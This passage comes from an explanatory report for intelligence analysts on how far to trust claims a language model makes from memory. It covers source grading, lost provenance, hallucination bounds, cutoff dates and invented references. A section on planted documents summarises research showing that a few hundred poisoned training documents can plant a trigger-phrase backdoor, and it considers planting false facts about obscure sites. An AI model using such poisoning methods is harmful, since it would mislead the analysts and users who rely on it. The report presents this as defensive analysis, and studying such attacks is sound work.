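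His sample was small, and he had excluded 12 other officers for incoherent answers. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) report a larger, more recent study in *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments of information*. They showed 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 non-experts grades such as A5 or C1 without any report attached. The participants rated how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with each grade would be, and how likely they would be to use it. They answered most of the questions twice so that the researchers could check whether their answers were consistent.

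Both ratings influenced the answers, but their relative weight depended on the question. When judging trustworthiness, the analysts relied more on the reliability letter. They considered A5 information more trustworthy than E1 information, yet rated E1 information more likely to be accurate. Neither rating clearly dominated judgments of usefulness and informativeness. This differs from Samet's result, possibly because his captains judged a concrete event, while Kelly and colleagues supplied only the grade.

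People were most consistent with themselves when the letter and number differed moderately, as in A3. They were less consistent when the two conflicted completely, as in A5, or matched completely, as in A1. Earlier research found that people judged matching grades most consistently, but that result may have come from the scoring formula. The differences were modest, and among the non-experts the gap between moderate and complete matches was not statistically significant. Perhaps more worryingly, the professionals and the non-experts gave broadly similar answers, which suggests that experience in intelligence does little to standardise how people read the scale.

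### What a reader would make of the model's grade

These habits could make a weak claim look strong. Suppose an agency gives the model in the invented test a B for its overall score of 92 per cent. An analyst enters the B for the claim about the compound and, like most people in the field exercise, adds a matching 2. Samet's captains put the chance that a B2 report was true at 81 per cent on average, but the model was right on only 40 per cent of questions about military buildings. Although nobody has lied, the officer reading the file is about twice as confident as the test results justify.

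F6 avoids that error, but its effect on readers is largely unknown. Samet left F and 6 out of the tasks in which captains estimated how likely a report was to be true, reasoning that no number could sensibly be attached to them. Kelly and colleagues tested only A, C and E with 1, 3 and 5. A 1967 study by Meeland and Rhyne included all 36 combinations, but according to Samet it measured only people's relative confidence in the grades. One officer might read F6 as "probably wrong" and another as "plausible, but nobody has checked". The second reading could be enough to keep the compound on a list of possible targets.

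F is still the most defensible letter for that claim, unless the agency has tested the same version of the model on closely similar questions. The number should stay at 6 until the analyst compares the claim with something the model could not have learned from, such as the recent photograph. An F could also mean a new informant whom the agency expects to know better in a month, so the analyst should write next to the grade that the claim came from a language model and that nobody has identified a source behind it.

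## How training keeps a fact and loses its source

A claim from memory has no source to grade because training does not preserve the link between a fact and the documents that stated it. Other information about those documents may survive, such as which kinds of text tend to be worth learning from. Tracing how training uses a single page can help us judge whether any of that information could help the analyst with the walled compound.

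### From a page to the weights

Suppose the training data includes a page from a government gazette that contains the sentence "The walled compound on the river road is a logistics headquarters." Software first splits the page into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each one a number. "Headquarters" might be a single token, while the name of a small town might take four.

Suppose that after "The walled compound on the river road is a", the model gives the correct next token, "logistics", a probability of 1 per cent. The training algorithm calculates a penalty, the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 4.6. The penalty would be 0.7 at a probability of 50 per cent and zero at 100 per cent. The algorithm then calculates whether a slight increase or decrease in each weight would reduce the penalty, and moves the weight a tiny distance in that direction.

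The algorithm combines the adjustments from many passages into one step before it changes the weights. Suppose one weight starts at 0.400. The gazette alone would raise it by 0.003, a magazine article about the same compound would raise it by 0.002, and an unrelated recipe would lower it by 0.001. The new value is 0.404. Many other combinations of pages would have given the same result, so the value doesn't show which pages were used. Billions of weights hold far more information than one, but they don't include a list of documents.

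When several pages state the same fact, training on them adjusts the model's weights in mostly the same direction, and the adjustments add up. After enough of them, the model completes the sentence about the compound correctly. That answer may not come from any single page. If the developer had left the gazette out of the training data, the magazine article and a few other pages might have been enough to produce it.

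A developer can keep a log of the documents used in training and their order. The log could show that the gazette was in the training data, but not that the answer came from it. Estimating that takes separate methods.

### Common facts and rare ones

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much this process stores. They invented biographies of millions of people, so they knew exactly how often each fact appeared, and trained small models similar to OpenAI's GPT-2 on them. The best models stored at least 2 bits per weight after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and at least 1 bit per weight after 100 exposures. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

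An exposure is one statement of a fact, in any wording. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that one pass through a large web crawl might expose a model to the capital of the United States a million times. The function of a particular compound might appear once or never.

Variety of wording also affects recall. In earlier experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li found that if each person's biography always used the same sentences, a model could reproduce the sentences but answer almost no questions about them. Training on fifty websites that copy a gazette entry word for word may therefore improve recall less than training on fifty articles that each word the fact differently.

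The details of one invented person came to about 48 bits, the capacity of about 24 weights, but nobody could identify the 24 weights that held them. A model computes in a series of layers. When Allen-Zhu and Li removed the last layer from models near their capacity, the models could lose far more knowledge than that layer's proportional share. They compare this storage to a safe with combination locks, and call their account preliminary.

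Naming a source is difficult because a model best recalls facts that thousands of documents state, and no single document is the source of such a fact. A fact that only one document states has an identifiable source, but the model is much less likely to have learned it properly.

### What once-seen facts reveal about missing ones

A model often answers even when its training data didn't contain the fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong.

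Kalai and colleagues argue that training makes some of these errors predictable. They compare producing a true statement with judging whether a given statement is true. Any language model can do the second task, at least crudely, if we count statements to which it assigns more than a certain probability as true and the rest as false. They prove that a model's error rate when producing statements is at least about twice its error rate when judging them this way. If the training data contains no information about someone's birthday, no method can distinguish the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so a model that offers a date will usually be wrong.

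We can estimate how often such gaps will come up. Suppose a tiny training set contains ten statements about the functions of buildings. Four describe the defence ministry, three describe the central bank, and a radar station, a depot and a barracks get one statement each. So 30 per cent of the statements concern a building that appears only once. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, about 30 per cent of further statements from the same stream would then concern buildings that the set does not mention. The reasoning is that if new buildings were still turning up this often when the collection stopped, there are probably many more to come.

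Kalai and colleagues call the share of once-seen facts the singleton rate. For facts with no pattern behind them, they prove that, with at least 99 per cent probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the singleton rate, E is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching the real frequencies. Ten statements are far too few for this formula to give a useful result. But suppose a training set has 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. The singleton rate is 20 per cent. The correction for wrong answers, 2/364, takes off about 0.5 percentage points and the correction for sample size about 1.5. The model should therefore get at least 18 per cent of birthdays wrong, less whatever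 δ comes to, and δ is usually small after the first stage of training.

Kalai and colleagues use the once-seen facts mainly to estimate how many other facts are missing from the training data, so their argument doesn't imply that the model gets the once-seen facts themselves wrong. They also describe a procedure whose error rate would be no higher than roughly the singleton rate, so the bound is close to the best that a well-calibrated model could achieve. Real models also learn rarely stated facts poorly.

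The formula cannot give the analyst an error rate for the compound. It assumes that each answer is random and independent of the others, but a building's neighbours and its place on a supply route may indicate its function. It also requires many possible wrong answers. If there were only four other plausible functions, the correction of 2/E would be 50 percentage points, and the bound would probably disappear. The argument still explains why a model can be excellent on capitals and poor on obscure compounds, even if every document in its training data is true.

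An earlier version, Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), did not allow for a model that answers "I don't know". The 2025 version does, and its authors stress that later training could teach a model to give that answer more often. They argue that the tests developers compete on discourage it. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and one gave partial credit, so a model that always guesses will tend to outscore one that admits what it doesn't know.

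### Whether training weighs the quality of a source

A model could lose the name of a source during training and still learn more from good sources than from bad ones. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested this with an artificial task in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They replaced the names of famous people with random strings, so that Cleopatra might become "xyz", and trained a model on questions and answers about the strings. The training text also included definitions, such as one stating that xyz is Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two meaningless tags, which stood for two publishers. One publisher's definitions always agreed with the questions and answers, and the other's never did.

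The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new people, without any questions that could show whether the definitions were right. It later answered questions about these people better if the definition had come from the reliable publisher, though nobody had told it which publisher to prefer. The difference was small but statistically significant, and was noticeable only in models with about a billion weights or more.

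A good reputation could also outweigh the evidence. In a variation where the reliable publisher was right about 95 per cent of people, the model absorbed that publisher's false definitions more than the other publisher's true ones. It is harder to explain why definitions with a new tag did better than those with the reliable publisher's tag when the researchers asked directly who a string referred to. They caution that they used only toy data.

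Allen-Zhu and Li found a related effect in 2024 when they mixed useful biographies with seven times as much junk. The junk was biographies of so many people that most of them appeared in training once or not at all. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the amount of useful knowledge the model could store fell by a factor of about 20. It fell only by a factor of 2 when they put a special token at the start of every useful biography, like putting "wikipedia.org" before each Wikipedia article. The model had learned from the data alone which label to attend to. But "useful" here meant that the facts came up repeatedly, so a propaganda site that repeats the same falsehood about a compound every week would also count as useful.

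By 2025, researchers were trying such labels on ordinary web text. The method in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) places each document's web address above its text for the first 90 per cent of training, then uses plain text for the last 10 per cent so that the finished model also works without addresses. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model trained with addresses on 60 billion tokens matched the average test performance of one trained without them on 100 billion. Labels giving each document's educational quality score, or its topic and format, made no noticeable difference. An address evidently gives the model useful information about the text that follows, but that information could be about style or likely vocabulary as much as accuracy.

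Labels can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), which used artificial languages instead of real text, found that models trained with labels did worse on short prompts because they were less able to infer what kind of text they were dealing with. They did better on long prompts, but an analyst's question about a compound is usually short.

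Models can learn false claims even from documents that carry an explicit warning, which is a clearer signal than a web address. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes models trained on invented documents that each began with a statement that the document was synthetic and false. The warnings weakened the models' belief in egregious falsehoods but had little or no effect on their belief in more plausible ones. When researchers showed the models the documents and asked whether they were trustworthy, the models easily recognised them as false, even though they had learned the contents in training.

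A May 2026 Ars Technica report, *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, describes a similar finding from the paper *Negation Neglect*. Models trained on false stories, including one in which Ed Sheeran won a 100-metre race, still treated them as true even when the training text attributed them to a debunked conspiracy website. When the text included specific corrections, such as the name of the real winner, the average belief rate across six claims was still 39.9 per cent. In an informal follow-up on the forum LessWrong, *gabeorosan's shortform*, gabeorosan reported that models believed claims noticeably less when the text attributed them to a known fiction author, or when a credible expert contradicted them, than when the text plainly stated that they were false.

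These results fit together if a label affects learning only after the model has seen many examples of what the label means. Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave their model ample evidence that one publisher was wrong, whereas a disclaimer at the top of a page is only an assertion that the page is wrong. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it at the scale of a commercial model. The analyst can't assume that training led the model to discount a bad source about the compound, especially since "logistics headquarters" is a believable claim.

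### Rating an outlet when asked

Models are fairly good at a different task, rating a publisher whose name is in front of them. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI Judgment*, gave six models the text of 2,286 news sites' homepages and compared the models' ratings with those of NewsGuard, whose staff rate sites on editorial standards and transparency. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85 to 97 per cent of the unreliable sites. They were less accurate on the reliable ones, and Llama 4 Maverick called 35 per cent of those unreliable. The models misjudged reliable right-leaning sites more often than reliable sites in the centre or on the left.

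Much of this judgment came from memory. When the researchers gave Gemini only a site's address, it scored 0.78 on a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 0.86 when it could read the homepage. GPT scored 0.77 with the address alone and 0.79 with the homepage. The models had evidently learned something about many publishers' reputations during training.

*Brand-as-Memory* (Liao and Cao, 2026) found a similar impression in models that read images. The study showed a model pictures of the same articles under eight different mastheads and measured how strongly it leaned towards calling the source credible. The model's ranking of the outlets had a correlation of 0.88 with the ranking by Media Bias/Fact Check, another rating service, though with only eight outlets the true figure could be much lower. The model ranked the Daily Mail above the Daily Mirror, and the rating service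 ranked them the other way round. The masthead had about 1.8 times as much influence as the quality of evidence in the article. An analyst who asks a model to assess a document should consider hiding the publisher's name and asking again.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models conflicting information from invented sources. The models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but simply repeating the less credible source's information could reverse this preference.

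The US Army's research laboratory has tested whether a model can follow a source whose reliability changes. In *Developing a Framework to Evaluate Credibility Tracking in Large Language Models* (Chandrasekaran, Zaroukian and colleagues, 2024), researchers gave the model BLOOM a 30-day record of a fictional weatherman's forecasts, each marked correct or incorrect, and had it continue the record for day 31. In some versions the weatherman's accuracy changed on day 16. The researchers ran each version 20 times and compared the share of correct forecasts in the continuations with the share in the recent record. In one version the weatherman had been right half the time, but he was right in 85 per cent of BLOOM's continuations.

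They averaged these mismatches into a score from 0, for a perfect match, to 1. An earlier study scored 0.36 and an exact repeat scored 0.44, so 20 runs are too few for precise conclusions. Adding "likely" or "probably" to the request improved the match, but "most likely" made it worse. BLOOM dates from July 2022, and current models may do much better. The test is still a good one for an agency to copy, because an analyst must revise a source's Admiralty letter in the same way when its record changes.

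### Remembering which outlet a fact came from

In all these tests, the researchers gave the model the source's name or record. The analyst with the compound has the opposite problem, because they have the fact but not its source. Psychologists call the human ability to solve this problem source monitoring. It lets a person work out whether they read something in a newspaper, heard it from a friend or imagined it.

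Several researchers have borrowed the idea for language models, but they usually study sources within a single conversation. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether a model could tell words it had produced from words it had received. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights identified the received words correctly 94 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the set-up, while a smaller Gemma model did no better than chance in one version. Most mistakes occurred when the model had failed to reproduce the word correctly.

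Other work tries to distinguish claims that come from memory from those that come from context. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) compares a model's internal activity with and without a retrieved document, but warns that this method cannot certify the source of any one answer. *Cited but Unused* (2026) suggests that this is hard because, once a supporting document is in the prompt, a memorised claim looks the same inside the model as one taken from the document. Asking the question before supplying any document is more informative. Across the models tested, they produced the answer without a document for 33 to 84 per cent of claims from memory, but also for 10 to 60 per cent of claims from context. An analyst can easily try this with a chatbot, but the result is only a hint because these ranges overlap.

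One can also ask the model whether it used the document or its own knowledge. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, tested what determines the reply. They had four models answer simple factual questions, then altered the models' stored internal state before asking about the source. Removing or replacing the document at that stage never changed the reply, but copying in the state from another run that had produced the same answer with a different document always did. The reply therefore depends on a trace left by producing the answer and isn't just a guess based on the wording. The researchers don't claim that such replies are generally accurate. Even if the reply "my own knowledge" is accurate, the analyst still doesn't know where that knowledge came from.

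The 2023 experiment with the two publishers included the closest thing to a direct test of memory for training sources. Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked the trained model about a person and used a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to try to determine from the model's internal activity which publisher had supplied that person's definition. When the definitions had the order publisher, string, name, the probe did no better than chance, even though the model had learned more from the reliable publisher.

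The probe succeeded when the string came before the publisher, probably because a model learns to predict later words from earlier ones. If the publisher comes first, the model learns to predict the fact from the publisher, but not the reverse. Web addresses and mastheads usually come before the text too, so a model trained on them might learn what the gazette tends to publish but be unable to recall the gazette when given the compound. A sentence such as "The compound is a logistics headquarters, according to the gazette" would make it more likely to recall the source. Applying the result to the gazette is an extrapolation from random strings, and a failed probe does not prove that the information is absent.

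A model can retain some information about how it acquired a fact. In *Fresh in memory* (2025), Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger trained a small model on six sets of facts one after another. A probe could distinguish the first set from the last with over 90 per cent accuracy, and after further training the model itself could report the stage at which it had learned a fact with about 80 per cent accuracy. When the researchers continued training on all six sets mixed together, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The retained information indicated roughly how recently the model had been trained on the facts, but not who wrote them.

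No one appears to have published a test that asks a commercial model which outlet a remembered fact came from and checks the reply against the model's training data. Such a test would need a model whose training data is public. *NanoKnow* (2026) completes one step of it for one small open model by sorting questions according to whether their answers appear in the training data. Testers would also have to rule out good guesses. If a model names a shipping newspaper as the source of a fact about a freighter, it may only have matched the subject to a likely publisher. The safest design would assign invented facts to outlets at random, so that the subject gave no clue to the source.

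Without such a test, an analyst who asks the model where it learned about the compound should treat the reply as another claim from memory. Suppose the model names the government gazette and rates it highly reliable. The rating may well be right, because models have learned a lot about well-known publishers. But the model could have named the gazette only because gazettes often list official buildings, so the analyst should find the entry before copying the gazette's name or rating into the file.

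## Age, gaps and planted falsehoods in the training data

An analyst who can't identify the document behind a claim from memory can try to describe the training data as a whole. Similarly, an analyst who knows only that an anonymous caller works somewhere in a port can still say roughly what the caller might have seen. Several factors in Directive 206 seem to allow this kind of general description, including currency, access, completeness, bias, and denial and deception.

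### What a cutoff date means

Developers often publish a cutoff, the date at which they stopped collecting text for training. The training data also contains text from many earlier years, and much of it stays there after the facts change. A model with a cutoff of December 2023 may therefore give answers that were already out of date by then.

Suppose the army left a walled compound in 2021 and a school moved in. In December 2023, forty web pages still call the compound a logistics headquarters and two mention the school. Training on these pages would push the model much harder towards "headquarters". The model's answer would be more than two years out of date, even though the developer's cutoff date was accurate.

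Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, measured this effect with Wikipedia. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited pages, from April 2016 to April 2023, and calculated each model's perplexity on the opening of every version. Perplexity comes from the penalty that developers use in training. An average penalty of 2.3 per token gives a perplexity of about 10, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A low perplexity means the text resembles what the model learned. Cheng and colleagues call the month with the lowest perplexity the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

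Models trained on the Pile dataset had an effective cutoff of March 2020, the date of the dataset's Wikipedia copy. The RedPajama model had an effective cutoff of mid-2019, even though its training data included a 2023 copy of Wikipedia.

The training data was public, so the researchers could look for the reason. More than 80 per cent of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's data were versions from before 2023. Many came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages whose 2023 collections contain Wikipedia text dating back to 2016. Software meant to remove duplicates missed copies that differed only in spacing or citation numbers. One model's developers had excluded Wikipedia's own site, but the model still matched Wikipedia pages from around January 2020 because other websites had copied them.

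van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, repeated the measurement on newer models. Llama 3.1 8B, with a cutoff of December 2023, best matched Wikipedia as it stood in May 2019. They also tried a method based on grammar. A model given the words "In 1960 there" will probably continue with "was", while a year far in the future makes "will" more likely. The year in which present and future verbs overtake past ones indicates what the model treats as the present. Across 13 models, this estimate differed from the training cutoff by about 10 months on average, compared with 2.7 years for the Wikipedia method.

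The two methods probably measure different things. Verb tenses reflect how recent the training text gets, whereas the Wikipedia test shows which version of a much-copied page had the most influence. The Wikipedia test matters more for the compound, because an old description may have spread to many sites. Putting today's date in the question is unlikely to help. When van Adrichem and colleagues told models that it was a different year and then asked them the year, the models gave the new one in 94.6 per cent of cases, but their verb tenses shifted to match in only 1.7 per cent.

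### Different cutoffs for different subjects

Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, tested models on 1,713 questions about news events that were hard to predict. They scored the answers from 0 to 2 and used a statistical method to find the dates when scores suddenly fell. They also asked each model for its cutoff.

| Model | Developer's cutoff | Model's own answer | Dates at which scores fell |
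|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | None found | September 2023 | July 2024 |

The models sometimes gave cutoff dates for themselves that were wrong by years, so an analyst shouldn't copy one into a descriptor. The developer's stated cutoff isn't a strict upper limit either. GPT-3.5 Turbo's was September 2021, but its scores fell in that month and again in April 2022, which suggests that it had learned about some events after the stated cutoff.

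Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and to 0.05 in December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the first drop may mark the end of an early phase of training. However, scores fell in the same month for at least a dozen of the models they tested, from nine developers. The questions may have become harder then, or the developers may have relied on the same web data.

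The results differ again for financial facts. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,226 dated US facts, including inflation figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions. They excluded numerical questions that a model could answer by repeating the previous month's value. GPT-5's accuracy held up until the third quarter of 2024, its stated cutoff. Llama 3.3 70B did no better than guessing after mid-2021, about two years before its final drop on news questions and ten quarters before its stated cutoff.

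This is probably because a major news event appears in thousands of articles within days, while last month's exchange rate appears in far fewer. A change at an obscure compound might appear in none. The analyst therefore can't assume that either date applies to military buildings. Testing this would require buildings whose function changed at a known time.

*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to sort the answers to such a test by comparing the officeholder a model names with the dates each person held the office and with the model's cutoff. This separates answers that were right at the cutoff from those that were already wrong by then. An agency could do the same with the successive uses of a building, although it would first need a reliable history of those uses.

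### What public text leaves out

The closest equivalent in training data to an informant's access is what the writers could have known and were willing to publish. Officers who know what a compound contains mostly write about it in classified documents, which a commercial developer should not have. People who write about it publicly are more likely to be journalists, neighbours, hobbyists studying satellite images, or officials with a reason to mislead.

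Local facts are also easy to miss. A village council might record a new school only on paper or on a website that no crawler visits. Even if the training data includes a page about the school, it may be the only page that mentions it, and models learn such facts poorly.

The tests of cutoff dates have similar gaps. Pęzik and colleagues drew all their questions from eleven British and American news outlets, and just over half came from the Independent and the Daily Mail. An average of about ten outlets had reported each story, so even the obscure ones were fairly well known. Qian and colleagues tested only US facts and warn that results for other regions may differ. A model would probably do worse on a compound that only a small local newspaper had mentioned, in a language with little text online, but neither study shows by how much.

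A model doesn't necessarily remember facts that its training data covers well. Month-end share prices of large American companies are easy to find online, yet GPT-5 chose the right price from four options only 59 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 33 per cent. Some of those months fell after the models' cutoffs, so poor recall may not explain every error.

Because of these gaps, a model's failure to mention something is only weak evidence that it doesn't exist. If the model doesn't mention a school when asked about the compound, the analyst shouldn't treat this as a sign that there is no school.

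The same gaps also cause bias. If most public writing about a country's army comes from its opponents, the training data will contain many hostile claims and few corrections. An analyst who knows the region's press can warn the reader about this bias, but can't say which side the sentence about the compound came from.

### Planted documents

Armed forces tried to deceive each other's analysts long before language models existed, and falsehoods meant for those analysts can also end up in a model's training data. For example, an army might publicly describe an empty compound as a headquarters to draw attention from the real one, and the story can enter the training data if journalists repeat it.

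Someone could also write false documents to influence a model. Researchers once assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent, which is a huge amount of text for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

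Researchers trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, adding 100, 250 or 500 malicious documents to the training data to make the models produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, compared with the roughly 260 million that would make up 0.1 per cent of the training data for a model with 13 billion weights.

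The researchers taught the models a behaviour rather than a fact, so we can't conclude from their results that 250 web pages are enough to plant a false claim about a building. Anthropic limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". The researchers didn't test whether the effect would survive the later training that turns a model into a useful assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened it. Many commercial models are also much larger than the ones they tested.

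The result is still worrying for obscure subjects. There might be no true statements in the training data to contradict a false claim about the compound, whereas an enormous number would contradict one about a country's capital. Allen-Zhu and Li found that small models could store many facts after about 100 exposures to each, so a few hundred pages with varied wording might well be enough to plant a false one. Someone would have to test this with planted facts before an agency could quantify the risk.

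### Search results and training data

Suppose a government runs a network of websites that look like local newspapers, and all of them report that a hospital is a weapons store. A chatbot that searches the web may find one of the pages and repeat the claim immediately, usually with a link, and the problem may disappear when the search company removes the site. If the pages enter the training data instead, the claim may appear only in a later model, but it can then remain for as long as anyone uses that model, and there will be no link to check.

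An audit that only asks chatbots about the network's stories would mix these effects. Suppose a chatbot repeats a false story in 30 of 100 answers, but in only 4 of 100 with web search switched off. Most of the problem then comes from search, and the remaining 4 answers may come from the chatbot agreeing with questions such as "Why did the army store weapons in the hospital?" rather than from its training. The auditor could check by asking similar questions about false stories that nobody has published. If the chatbot also accepts about 4 in 100 of those, the audit has found no sign that the network affected the model's training.

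If an auditor asks only about stories that no other outlet has covered, the search engine may not find a better source, and the audit will be a poor measure of what ordinary users see. Auditors should also keep a separate count of answers that mention the story in order to debunk it. An audit with these weaknesses could still be a good reason to check a chatbot's links, but it wouldn't justify stating in a source descriptor that hostile propaganda had shaped the model's memory.

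### What developers disclose and agencies can demand

Developers differ greatly in what they disclose. Pęzik and colleagues found no stated cutoff for the models they tested from Amazon, DeepSeek and Mistral, and Qian and colleagues found none for DeepSeek-V3.2 in 2026. OpenAI and Meta state a cutoff date for the models in these studies. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its OLMo models, so outsiders can count how often a year or a name appears. For the compound, such a count would be far more useful than a cutoff date.

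A US statute, reproduced on congress.wiki, gave the Director of National Intelligence until December 2024 to set policies that include minimum documentation requirements for AI that intelligence agencies buy from companies. The policies must also specify when agencies should test models for vulnerability to techniques meant to undermine the models' integrity, which would presumably include planted documents. They apply "to the greatest extent possible" to public models hosted in classified environments. Like Directive 505, the statute does not expressly require documentation of the ordinary web pages in the training data. It also places duties on the Director, not directly on developers.

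ODNI's Directive 505 requires agencies to be able to audit their AI, including the "associated hardware, software, and data". An agency could argue that this includes a commercial model's training data, but the directive doesn't settle the point. The agency would therefore be wise to ask for access to the data, or at least for answers to specific questions about it, before signing a contract.

In 2024, ODNI issued interim guidance on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies adapt for many uses. According to Feldman (2026), in *The Collection Fallacy*, it was the first attempt to apply Executive Order 12333, which governs intelligence collection, to these models. Feldman points out that the existing rules were designed for databases, which work differently from trained models. *Common Intelligence Community Interim Guidance*, a summary in the AI policy archive AGORA,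 lists lawful acquisition, protection of information about Americans, and regular privacy reviews among the requirements. An agency could meet all of these and still not know how old a model's information about foreign military sites is.

### From the whole training set to one claim

The analyst can support a few statements about the training data as a whole. They can give the developer's cutoff date and warn that the information may be much older. They can also say that the developer probably had no access to classified reporting, that coverage of local facts is likely to be poor, and that the data may contain deliberate falsehoods. The warnings about age and access are the most useful because they give the reader a specific reason to order a new photograph.

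None of this gives the probability that the claim about the compound is out of date or false. Over 80 per cent of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's data predated 2023, but that doesn't mean a claim from that model has an 80 per cent chance of predating 2023. The figure describes versions of heavily edited Wikipedia pages, and the compound may have appeared on a single web page written in 2022, or on none. The warning about deception is even less specific, because it applies equally to the model's claim about the capital of Mongolia. If an analyst pastes the same paragraph under every claim a model makes from memory, readers will soon skip it.

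## References the model invents

An analyst who wants something more specific than a general warning about the training data can ask the model for a reference. Suppose the model replies that "Supply Structures of the Northern Command", an article by a named colonel in a 2019 issue of a defence journal, lists the walled compound as a logistics headquarters. This reference is also a claim from memory, so the article may not exist, even though the reference looks specific enough for the source field.

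### How a model produces a reference

A model predicts a reference one token at a time, like any other text. After a question about an army's supply lines, it gives a high probability to the surnames of people who write about armies, then to words common in the titles of such articles, then to a defence journal and a plausible year. It learns the format easily because its training data contains many references in the same few formats. The details of any one article appear far less often, and nothing in the calculation checks that the author, title and journal belong together.

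Many false titles combine real ones. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, give the example of "Privacy-Preserving Attribute-Based Access Control in Cloud Computing". No such paper existed, but one about grid computing had nearly the same title, and another was about access control in cloud computing.

The author's name can be real too. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined references to non-existent works in scientific papers. When the named author matched a real researcher, that person had on average 69 per cent more publications than the researchers named in comparable real references. So even if the analyst recognises the colonel as an expert on military supply, that is no evidence that he wrote the article.

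Models mostly produce references because someone asks for them, as in the prompt from ODNI's official example. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models 3,030 questions without requesting references and found no formal citations in the answers. Asking for five references pushes the model to supply five, even if only two relevant works exist.

An invented reference cites a work that does not exist or gives false details about a real one. The colonel's article might not exist, or he might have written a real article with a different title and date, which is worth checking for because it could be useful. The article might also exist exactly as described but discuss a different compound, or state that the army left this one in 2021. That reference wouldn't be invented, but it would be just as misleading, and a quick search for the title wouldn't reveal the problem.

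### Rates when models answer from memory

In 2023, Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked the 636 references by hand. As Naser recounts, 55 per cent of GPT-3.5's references and 18 per cent of GPT-4's were to works that did not exist. People still quote these figures, but both models are long out of date.

Newer models still invent references. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, asked 13 models from 2024 and 2025 for references in 40 fields of computer science. They counted a reference as invalid if its title didn't closely match any real work they could find. The rate ranged from 14 per cent for a DeepSeek model to 95 per cent for Tencent's Hunyuan, and GPT-5's was 51 per cent. These figures combine runs with and without web search, which made no consistent difference.

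Naser tested ten models, most of them small and cheap, without search. Depending on the model, between 11 and 57 per cent of the references failed to match a record in three scholarly databases. GPT-5-mini had the lowest rate, far below what Xu and colleagues found for the larger GPT-5. The design of the tests probably explains much of the difference. Xu and colleagues required 10, 20 or 30 references at a time. In Naser's test, GPT-5-mini gave fewer than half as many references as some other models, and may have left out the ones it was less likely to get right. Newer models aren't always better, since Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than Haiku 3.5.

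*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (September 2026) also reports roughly tenfold differences between models without search. Most responses cited at least one paper that the researchers could not find in the index. Because models differ this much, an agency that wants a rate should test its own model on its own kind of question.

As with other facts, models get references wrong more often when little has been written about the subject. Naser describes a study by Linardon and colleagues in which GPT-4o invented 6 per cent of its references on major depression but 28 to 29 per cent on less familiar disorders. He also cites a study in which the rate exceeded 80 per cent for prompts about lower-income countries. Models also do worse with recent work. In Xu and colleagues' test, 28 per cent of the references dated 2000 were invalid, compared with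 99 per cent of those dated 2025. None of these researchers tested references about military sites, but an obscure compound in a poorly documented country is much more like their worst cases than their best ones.

### What web search changes

A model with web search can copy a reference from a page instead of predicting it from memory, so one could reasonably expect search to solve the problem. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with search switched on, the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for the full reference.

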